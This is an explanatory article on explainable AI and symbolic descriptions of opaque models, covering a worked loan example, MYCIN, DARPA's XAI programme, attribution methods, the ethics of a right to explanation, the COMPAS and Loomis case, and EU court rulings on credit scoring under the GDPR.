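# Explainable AI and symbolic descriptions of opaque models

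## Opaque models, symbols and the aims of explainable AI

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. An algorithm trains a machine-learning model on examples by adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the data, without a programmer specifying how to tell one case from another. Many of the most accurate of these models, especially neural networks, are opaque. Anyone with access can inspect every number in such a model and still be unable to follow how it gets from input to output, which is why opaque models are also called black boxes.

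Opacity is tolerable in a film recommender but harder to accept where someone has to answer for the result. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) names healthcare, finance and law as fields where people remain liable for a decision, or have to explain it, even when software suggested it.

One old and still active response to opaque models is to describe them in symbols. A symbolic description, such as an if-then rule, a decision tree (a branching series of tests), a program or a logical formula, is made of discrete, meaningful units that combine by grammatical rules. It has to match what the model does and be usable by a person, and meeting one requirement does not ensure meeting the other.

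### Symbols and arrays of numbers

Numbers are also symbols in the everyday sense, so the distinction between symbolic and sub-symbolic models needs a definition. Ciatto and colleagues take one from earlier work on knowledge representation. A symbolic knowledge representation must (a) use a set of symbols, (b) let them combine, in possibly infinitely many ways, under precise grammatical rules, and (c) allow each symbol and each permitted combination to be given a meaning in the domain.

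Logic meets all three conditions. With the words "income" and "guarantor" and the connectives AND, OR and NOT, one can build infinitely many formulas, and anyone who knows what the words stand for can work out when each formula is true. A neural network operates on arrays of numbers whose size the designer fixes in advance, so condition (b) typically fails. Condition (c) often fails too, because networks often use distributed representations, in which information is spread across an array and a single number means almost nothing without the numbers around it. In a local representation, by contrast, every number stands for one identifiable thing, such as an applicant's age. According to the same review, recent authors use "sub-symbolic" for models that rely on distributed representations.

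The boundary is less clear for natural language, which is symbolic in a weaker sense than formulas are. Ciatto and colleagues accept plain human-readable text as a symbolic account of a model, but they advise against natural language for symbols that have to go into a model, because an algorithm must be able to process them.

### A loan decision with three inputs

A lender's whole model might be one artificial neuron. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and applies a function to the sum, in this case a threshold. This neuron has three yes/no inputs: adequate income (weight 0.9), no past default (1.1) and a guarantor, meaning someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not (2.3). A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The neuron approves the loan when the sum reaches 1.8.

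| Adequate income | No past default | Guarantor | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | refuse |
| yes | no | no | 0.9 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 1.1 | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | 2.0 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 2.3 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 3.2 | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 3.4 | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | 4.3 | approve |

The unit approves in exactly those rows where the formula "(income AND no default) OR guarantor" is true, so the formula is a complete and correct account of which applicants get a loan. But it doesn't show the weights, the threshold or how close an applicant came to that threshold. Weights of 1, 1 and 2 with a threshold of 2 would produce the same table, and so the same formula. If the lender raised the unit's threshold from 1.8 to 2.1, applicants with a good income and a clean record but no guarantor would no longer be approved, and the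 formula would become "guarantor".

The translation is easy here because there are only eight cases to check and every input already has a name. Each further yes/no input doubles the number of cases, so thirty inputs give more than a billion. Some inputs, such as pixel brightness, are not yes/no. An exact formula for a large model may well exist but be too long for anyone to read.

The other difficulty is naming the inputs. Suppose the lender instead gives the unit three numbers computed from the same facts. The first counts how many of "adequate income" and "no past default" hold, the second does the same for "no past default" and "guarantor", and the third for "adequate income" and "guarantor". With weights of −0.15, 1.25 and 1.05 and the old threshold of 1.8, the unit makes the same eight decisions as before. But a second number of 1 may now mean either a clean record or a guarantor, and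 the first number has a negative weight even though it rises only with facts in the applicant's favor. Someone reading the weights one at a time might conclude that adequate income counts against an applicant. This is a small example of a distributed representation, and a mild one, because a few lines of algebra recover the weight of each fact.

In a deep network, the training algorithm finds the mixture, so nobody has a key for decoding it. The mixing also runs through many layers of non-linear functions and up to billions of weights. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano describe a further obstacle in *Symbols and Neurons*, a review published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) in July 2026. A large network can rely on correlations that predict well in the data but mean nothing to the people concerned. A neat symbolic summary of such a network may look sensible but misrepresent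 it.

### From rule traces to learned models

The first explainable systems did not face this problem, because experts had supplied their knowledge as rules. The best-known is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections. Its rule 9 reads, in English: if the gram stain of the organism is negative and its shape is coccus (round), then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism is Neisseria. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how the program turned such rules into answers. The developers built every rule from a library of sixty primitive functions, each with a template for translating it into English, so the program could translate any rule mechanically. During a consultation, the program also built a "history tree", in which each node held a goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded or why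 it had failed.

In one consultation, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program moves one step up the tree and prints the goal there, which is to determine the category of the organism. It lists three facts already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) and then prints rule 37, under which an infection from outside the hospital would strongly suggest a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up another step. Typing HOW and the number of a listed fact moves down the tree. The program cites rule 27 for the oxygen requirement and, for the gram stain, reports that the doctor entered it herself at question 11.

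These explanations matched the program by construction, because it printed the rules it had run. But Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the early logical systems' traces fell short of what users needed in order to understand, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not yet a sufficient explanation, and that the systems themselves were too brittle for real-world complexity. As research turned to learned models in the 1990s and 2000s, accuracy improved, but the models no longer produced such traces.

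Interest revived in the mid-2010s, helped considerably by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA announced an XAI programme in 2016, started it in May 2017 and ran it until 2021. It defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his slides for a 2017 update, Gunning (2017) restated these aims as questions that a user should be able to answer: why the system did that and not something else, when it succeeds and when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

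DARPA backed three technical strategies. Under "deep explanation", teams modified neural networks to learn more explainable internal representations or to generate explanations themselves. "Interpretable models" meant learning methods that produce more structured or causal models. "Model induction" meant experimenting on any model as a black box to infer an approximate, explainable one. A programme chart showed the most accurate techniques as the least explainable. Gunning and Aha call the chart notional, and Stan and colleagues note that some researchers consider the trade-off between accuracy and explainability a myth. Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, because DARPA wanted to judge explanations by their effect on users in experiments rather than by inspecting the model alone.

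The intended user was someone who relies on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst sorting through its recommendations, rather than someone the system makes decisions about.

### Who wants explanations, and for what

Researchers have never agreed on what "explainable" means. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, attribute this to several communities using the word with different but broadly compatible needs in mind. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define explainability relative to a particular audience. A system is explainable when the reasons or details it gives let that audience understand how it works. The list of audiences varies between authors. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), for example, covers users, developers, affected parties,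 deployers and regulators.

Engineers want explanations for debugging. A standard example is a medical model whose predictions depend on the patient's identification number, because that number happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. The fault is very hard to find from the predictions alone, but obvious once an explanation lists the number as a reason. Debugging is the main use in practice. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that most explanations in use went to the engineers who had built the model, and few to the people it affected. Interviewees' reasons for withholding explanations were that they often clashed with the judgement of domain experts, some took too long to compute, and some could leak private data. The finding needs some caution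 because the interviews are several years old and many of the organisations belonged to a single industry partnership. But *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommenders, still cites it as the general picture, along with a warning that data scientists often over-trust and misuse the tools.

Firms and their managers want justifications they can show to a customer who asks about an underwriting decision. One company described this to Bhatt and colleagues as having to "show your work". End users, such as loan officers or doctors who use a model's predictions, need appropriate trust. Explanations should therefore help them reject a bad model rather than persuade them to accept wrong outputs.

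Regulators and auditors oversee AI systems, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that they may ask for rigorous documentation of compliance more than for an explanation of any single output. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites a longer list of such groups from the engineering standard IEEE P7001, including safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses.

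A person affected by a decision can also use an explanation to contest it, and some jurisdictions give this a legal basis under the disputed name of a "right to explanation". For example, an applicant with an adequate income, a default on file and no guarantor gets a sum of 0.9, and the loan unit refuses her. She can see from the formula, but not from the sum alone, that the refusal depends on the default record, which she may know to be wrong, and that a guarantor would also change the outcome.

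Finally, scientists may care less about the model than about what it has learned from the data. Ciatto and colleagues give acquiring this knowledge as a second purpose of extracting symbols from a trained model, since extraction can be faster than writing the knowledge down by hand. If a network predicts a material's behaviour better than any existing theory, a readable formula taken from it might be a discovery.

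*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues which found that these stakeholder groups are not clearly separate in practice. For example, an engineer at a bank may both debug a model and defend it to an auditor, and an explanation that helps with the first task may not help with the second.

### The terms of the debate

A local explanation concerns one output, such as a decision to reject one applicant, while a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. None of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported using global methods in a deployed system.

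Post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a finished model. The alternative, interpretability by design, is to build a model that a person can follow directly. Many post-hoc methods use a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, either on all inputs or only on those close to a single case. When the surrogate is symbolic, the procedure is a form of knowledge extraction, which Ciatto and colleagues define as any algorithm that takes a trained sub-symbolic model and returns symbolic knowledge reflecting its behaviour "with high fidelity". Knowledge injection instead makes a sub-symbolic model compute with, or conform to, symbolic knowledge that people supply. For example, a lender might train a network with a penalty for every case in which it breaks a lending rule.

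Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Accuracy compares a model with the world, for example by checking whether the borrowers it approved repaid. Fidelity compares a surrogate with the model it describes, and is the share of cases in which the two give the same output. A fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows which cases it was measured on. The surrogate "approve if there is a guarantor" agrees with the loan unit in seven of the eight rows of the table, so its fidelity is 87.5% if all rows are equally common, which they rarely are. If sixty of every hundred applicants have a good income, a clean record and no guarantor, its fidelity is 40%.

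Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, beyond merely agreeing with that output. Suppose the lender's model ignores guarantors and uses the applicant's postcode, but in every case tested so far the applicants from the favoured postcodes happen to be the ones with guarantors. A rule based on guarantors then has perfect fidelity on those cases but misdescribes how the model works. Many papers use the term loosely, calling an explanation "faithful" when they have only measured agreement between outputs.

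The last term is comprehensibility, or how well people can understand and use a description. The idea predates XAI. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues trace it to Ryszard Michalski, who held that machine induction should produce symbolic descriptions similar to a human expert's, with components that a reader can take in as single chunks. Symbolic form does not guarantee comprehensibility, since a rule with four hundred conditions is symbolic but useless to nearly everyone. Stan and colleagues point to size, presentation and the choice of logical form as factors. Logical form matters even in the loan example. The formula "(income OR guarantor) AND (no default OR guarantor)" covers exactly the same applicants as the earlier one, but most readers would need a moment to see that a guarantor alone is enough.

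### Scores without structure

The most widely used explanations come from attribution methods, which score each input variable by its influence on the output. These scores are not symbolic in this sense. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction of any classifier by perturbing the input. For a text, LIME deletes words at random, runs the model on each altered version, and fits the results with a linear model that uses only a few words, giving more weight to versions close to the original. Formally, it picks the simple model *g* that minimises L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where L measures how badly *g* imitates the opaque model *f* near the input, π defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity. In one test, LIME showed that a classifier that separated posts on atheism from posts on Christianity with 94% accuracy relied partly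 on the word "Posting". This word was part of the message header and appeared in 22% of the training texts, almost always in those on atheism. SHAP scores each variable by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the difference the variable makes over every order in which the variables could be added. Saliency maps highlight the pixels of an image that most affect the output.

Such scores can expose a bad model, as the newsgroup case shows, but they don't show how the variables combine. If an absent variable counts as a "no", the applicant with all three advantages has Shapley values under the loan unit of 2/3 for the guarantor and 1/6 each for income and the clean record. She has the same values under a stricter lender that follows the rule "guarantor AND (income OR no default)". Yet if her guarantor withdrew, the loan unit would still approve her and the stricter lender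 would not. A rule preserves this difference, which is the main technical argument for symbolic descriptions, but the argument holds only if the rule describes the model correctly.

### How much work there is, and of what kind

In their review, Ciatto and colleagues catalogued 132 extraction methods and 117 injection methods. Stan and colleagues limited their review to deep learning studies from January 2017 to June 2025. Of the 273 studies they included, 79 were on extraction, 71 on injection and 123 on what they call hybrids, architectures that run symbolic reasoning as part of the model's own computation. They report a shift towards hybrids after 2020, while extraction levelled off.

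The shares are more informative than the totals because the JAIR review admitted only highly ranked journals and conferences, and narrowed 3,749 reports to 535 representatives of 58 topics before reading those in full. The review acknowledges that search terms such as "symbolic" and "logic" can miss central work that uses a different vocabulary, such as work on concept bottlenecks, which are networks that must predict named human concepts before they predict anything else. It also found few studies that had tested explanations on people.

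Researchers who favour symbols disagree about where to use them. Some leave the trained model unchanged and summarise it in rules and trees, or in automata, programs and formulas when its behaviour unfolds in steps or follows an equation. Others want explanations that come with a proof of correctness. Researchers who study the internals of networks link their parts to human concepts, while a rival camp builds models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones. Language models have also led to the proposal that a model should explain itself in words. How much any of this helps the applicant with the faulty default record depends partly on whether the lender has to give her reasons.

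## Whether people are owed reasons for decisions that affect them

Even if no law required the lender to explain a refusal, the applicant with the faulty default record might have a moral claim to a reason. Researchers in explainable AI often take such claims for granted. Ciatto and colleagues, for example, call a lack of interpretability "a no-go" in applications where safety or ethics is critical. Jongepier and Keymolen observe in *Explanation and agency* that much of the field studies what explanations are and how to program them, and pays much less attention to why anyone should receive one.

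Some codes of AI ethics include a principle of "explicability", which usually combines two demands: people should be able to find out how a system works, and someone should be accountable for what it does. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) criticises this principle. One difficulty is that a principle applying to AI as such covers systems whose mistakes hardly matter but leaves out a human tribunal that gives no reasons. Narrower arguments start from what the affected person needs, and they lead to different answers. A rejected loan applicant may need the reason for her own refusal, the lender's general rule, or only evidence that the lender's model performs well.

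### Mistakes, appeals and plans

The simplest argument for giving people reasons is that it helps them catch errors. Decision-makers sometimes act on false information, and the person affected is often best placed to notice, but only if she knows which facts affected the decision. A loan applicant therefore needs to know why she herself was refused. Unfair treatment of a whole group is harder for her to detect and takes figures on many cases, because a single refusal looks much the same whether or not the lender refuses people like her too often.

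To contest a decision, people need to know the reasons for the general rule behind it, as well as the fact that counted against them. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives the example of Kyle Behm, who applied for a number of service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment commission. Most applicants with the same clue would not have acted on it. Someone who learns that she was denied a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or how doubtful that is. She needs to know the employer's grounds for using credit scores at all.

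Vredenburgh's own argument covers planning as well as appeals. She takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the view that a right limits decision-makers' discretion. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose no burden that anyone could reasonably reject. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to have a say in the rules, arrange one's conduct to meet them, and hold decision-makers to account when they misapply them. It becomes weighty in hierarchies that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and the credit market. An institution that punishes people under rules they had no chance to follow lacks legitimacy, whether software or an ordinary bureaucracy makes it opaque. Her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*.

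She concludes that people have a right to two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can criticise the rule or its application. A causal explanation tells them what generally brings about the outcome the rule rewards, for example which habits make borrowers more likely to repay. Neither describes how an individual decision was made. She deliberately avoids the popular alternative of telling an applicant which change to her inputs would have changed the model's output. People who know only the proxies a model uses may try to improve their scores on those proxies without becoming any better at repaying loans.

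### How accurate the rule has to be

Vredenburgh considers the burden of providing explanations the most serious challenge to her argument. A short general rule is easy to provide but may be too crude to help anyone, while an account fitted to each person would demand too much of decision-makers. She proposes a high-level rule and free access to experts, similar to welfare caseworkers, who help people apply it. For a neural network, she would accept a surrogate model that has explicit rules and has been tested on new inputs, while the network continues to make the decisions.

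A surrogate can match the decision in a person's own case and still omit their best ground for appeal. In the loan example, the surrogate "approve if there is a guarantor" and the loan unit both refuse the applicant with the faulty record. But from the surrogate she would learn only that she needs a guarantor, not that correcting her record would also get her the loan.

Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, and that some processes may be describable only by very abstract and somewhat inaccurate rules. Her answer depends on the stakes. If a system imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, she would rule out an opaque procedure that gives them no chance to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits people compete for, a rougher rule may be enough, provided it leaves the competitors equally well placed.

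People can sometimes challenge a decision if they know the general rule behind it, even without an explanation of their own case. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect overpaid welfare benefits, which treated each person's annual income as if it had been earned evenly across the year. People with seasonal or precarious work therefore received mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own cases. But that rule was exact and could be stated in one sentence, which is rarely true of a summary of a neural network.

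### Responsibility, respect and consent

Someone has to answer for a harmful decision, and it is hard to blame a doctor or judge for following a recommendation she could not assess. Either she can find out enough to know when to overrule the system, or responsibility shifts to the people who built, bought or approved it. On this argument, doctors and judges should be told how the system generally behaves and how it is known to fail. The person affected may benefit without ever seeing that information.

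The argument from respect applies even when an appeal would be hopeless. People need information about what shapes their lives in order to live by their own values. An institution that withholds its reasons for an important decision without good cause fails to treat the person affected as someone capable of understanding them. On this argument, the person is owed the true reason in their own case, so an explanation has to be faithful as well as plausible.

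It's less clear what would count as a true reason when the decision comes from a learned model. Vredenburgh distinguishes between a person's motives for an action, its causes, and the considerations in its favour. A neural network's output has causes, but only the people who chose to use the network had motives or can offer a justification. A loan applicant who is told that people with her spending pattern default more often has learned a cause, but she may still reasonably ask why the lender thinks it's fair to hold that pattern against her.

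In medicine, patients must consent to treatment, and for this they need to understand its risks and the alternatives. When a recommendation comes from a model that even the doctor can't follow, consent mainly requires evidence of how often such recommendations turn out well for similar patients, and a plain statement of what the model is designed to achieve. How the model works is less relevant to their choice, and most patients don't know how their medicines work either. The goal matters because a model that maximises survival may be a very poor fit for someone who would rather live for fewer months but spend them at home.

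Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, extend the idea of consent to businesses that collect personal data. They base a right to explanation on trust rather than on consent understood as a single, complete transaction, because firms later put the data to further uses.

### Eric Loomis and the COMPAS score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to estimate the risk that people with similar histories will reoffend. Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history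 and the risk assessment. The judge imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

Loomis appealed, partly because he couldn't check his COMPAS score: the developer, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the trial judge said that he would have passed the same one without the score. The court also reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, could verify the 21 questions and answers attached to it (one recorded twelve previous arrests), and could argue from other evidence that the score was wrong. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must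 also carry written warnings, including one about the secrecy.

He therefore knew the facts of his own case but not the rule COMPAS applied to them, so he could have spotted a wrong arrest count but couldn't have argued that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. The parties disagreed about how it used gender. Loomis claimed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each defendant with others of the same sex. The court held that either use was lawful because it improved accuracy. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem" and recorded that the lawyers had few answers when the judges asked how it worked. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect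 Loomis's right to due process.

Commercial secrecy prevented Loomis from seeing how COMPAS worked, whether or not the model was also too complex to understand. Abrahamson cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. A defendant in Loomis's position may need disclosure of the model more than a technique for explaining it.

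Two months before the ruling, journalists had shown that outsiders could learn a lot about COMPAS without its formula. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched scores from Broward County, Florida, with public records of later arrests. In its results, "higher risk" means a medium or high score, and "reoffended" means a new arrest within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
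|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because it was right about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, as the last row shows. ProPublica answered that this measure reflected the perspective of the judges who used the test. The first row matters more to a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal.

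Both sides' arithmetic was correct. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend, and *t* the share of reoffenders who are rated higher risk. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated higher risk is then *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*. In these data, *p* is 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If *v* and *t* had been the same for white defendants as for black defendants, at 63% and 72%, the score would still have wrongly rated about 27% of white non-reoffenders higher risk, compared with 45% of black non-reoffenders. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score that catches any reoffenders can equalise *v*, *t* and the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated higher risk.

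*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how the journalists had built their data set, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the last row but barely changes the first two, so the disparity ProPublica reported remains.

Publishing the formula would not have settled which row measures fairness. Loomis also could not have used figures like these to show that his own score was wrong. An audit can reveal a pattern across thousands of people, but someone challenging a single score still needs the facts and the rule behind it.

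### Treatments that nobody can explain

Medicine provides a strong argument against requiring explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still disagree about why lithium steadies mood. Patients accept such drugs because trials show that they work. Doctors have also trusted convincing mechanisms and been wrong. Giving patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack made physiological sense, but a large trial in the late 1980s found that some of these drugs increased deaths. On this view, patients are owed careful validation of an AI system, and explaining its inner workings adds little. A post-hoc explanation might even do harm. It is only approximate, and doctors can't tell whether it holds for a particular patient, so it may reassure them about a bad recommendation.

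A case from the 1990s tests this argument. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help hospitals decide whom to admit. Neural networks were the most accurate, but on one data set they beat logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the inputs, by only about 0.02 on the project's accuracy measure. Another method learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

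The rule was true of the data. Caruana (2017) explained in slides for a talk that doctors regarded asthmatics with pneumonia as being at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. Because of this care, they died less often than other patients. The models had learned the risk of death under the usual treatment, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know the risk without it. A hospital that followed the rule would have withheld the care that kept asthmatics' death rate low.

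The network had probably learned the same pattern from the same records, but nobody could read it to check. The researchers might have corrected it for asthma, but they worried about what else it had learned that the rules had missed, so they judged it too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. Their worry was reasonable. Caruana later reported in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that a newer readable model had shown the same misleading pattern for chest pain and heart disease, neither of which the rule learner had produced rules about.

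The readable rules exposed one fault and missed at least two others. They came from a separate model trained on the same data, so they revealed a misleading pattern in the data but did not show that the network had learned it, though that was a plausible inference.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the asthma pattern, because the asthmatics among them received intensive care too. A trial in which the model decided admissions could have revealed the problem, but only by sending asthmatics home, and Caruana notes that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical. Defenders of validation can reply that drug trials test a treatment as doctors will use it, whereas accuracy on old records is weak evidence of what happens when a model starts to change people's care. That is a fair reply, but where a proper trial would endanger patients,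 someone has to look for such faults by other means. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the same kind of model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under usual care, and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments.

The case supports showing the general rule to people who know enough medicine to be suspicious of it. It gives much less support to the claim that each patient should receive a reason for her own score.

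### Whether machines face a double standard

Human decision-makers are opaque too. A loan officer can't observe the processes in her own brain, and the reasons she gives may be rationalisations. Nobody asks her for more than an ordinary statement of her reasons, so a demand to trace every step of a model's computation would hold machines to a higher standard. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) similarly argue in *No right to an explanation* that advocates of such a right have no good grounds for demanding more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar areas of social and natural science policy.

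This is a good objection to the broad principle of explicability but a weaker one to Vredenburgh's argument, which applies to any unavoidable hierarchy and requires only high-level rules and the reasons for them. Human reasons can also be useful even if they don't accurately describe brain processes. If a loan officer says she refused someone because of a default, a colleague can ask whether she treats other defaults the same way, and her employer can hold her to the answer. A lender can be held to a rule extracted from a network only if it agrees to stand by that rule.

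A different objection is that explanation is only a means, and other means are often better. Audits can find discrimination, testing can find errors, and a new decision by a person can correct an unjust refusal. Karlan and Kugelberg develop this into a general case against a right to explanation. They consider explanations of single bureaucratic decisions, explanations of whole systems, and a version of the right based on public reason, the idea that those in power must justify their rules in terms that citizens can accept. They conclude that in most cases the right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases "too rare and scattered" to support a right.

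ProPublica's audit supports part of this, since it found the racial disparity without an explanation of the scores. But an audit would probably miss a default wrongly recorded in one applicant's file, and a loan officer who reconsidered the case from the same file would repeat the mistake. Nobody knows how rare such errors are, partly because people who never hear the reasons for a decision seldom discover the errors behind it. The argument from respect is also largely unaffected, because it doesn't treat explanation as a means to a better outcome.

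Karlan and Kugelberg's objection is more convincing where no single decision matters much but patterns matter a great deal, and Vredenburgh partly allows for this. She notes that US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for each adverse decision, while discrimination law requires a justification from employers only once there is evidence of unfairness. She defends the difference by arguing that one refusal of credit usually has higher stakes than one employer's rejection.

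## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

Credit is one of the few fields where the law already requires an explanation for a refusal. In the European Union, this duty comes mainly from data protection law, and the AI Act adds a newer one. In the United States, it comes from credit law that is older than most machine learning. The laws differ on who has to explain and whether the applicant learns why she was refused or how the lender's model works.

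### The disputed right in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller (the organisation responsible for the data) must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

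That list does not include an explanation. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears in Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but create no rights by themselves. Articles 13 and 14, which are binding, require controllers, when they obtain personal data, to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request.

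Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to have individual decisions explained, because legislators put that right only in a recital. Controllers must provide the information in Article 13 before making a decision, so it can only describe how a system works in general. Wachter and her colleagues read the identical words in Article 15 the same way. Under their reading, a lender could send every refused applicant the same page about credit scoring. Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for example to contest a decision, and that Articles 13 to 15 therefore do give a right to explanation.

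### When a score counts as a decision

Companies could avoid the duty to explain a decision if one of them calculated a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether someone will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

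OQ's case was the first in which the EU's highest court interpreted Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On a narrower reading, the scoring company SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't have given one because lenders generally don't have the information. The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that binds companies even if nobody invokes it.

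The ruling set no threshold for "strongly", so it's unclear how it applies to a loan officer who treats the score as one consideration among several.

### What "the logic involved" means

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court decided what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

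An expert appointed by a Vienna court said CK needed her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said she also needed a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The judges instead reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles do, that the main purpose of the right to information is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. People therefore have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. Even if the system is complex, the controller must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can tell which of her data were used.

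Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but they didn't make this a rule for every case. They also held that the agency had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had disclosed to CK.

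If a controller believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. A claim of secrecy therefore doesn't settle a European credit dispute, whereas it largely settled the matter for Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. The person seeking the explanation may still have to trust the authority's check.

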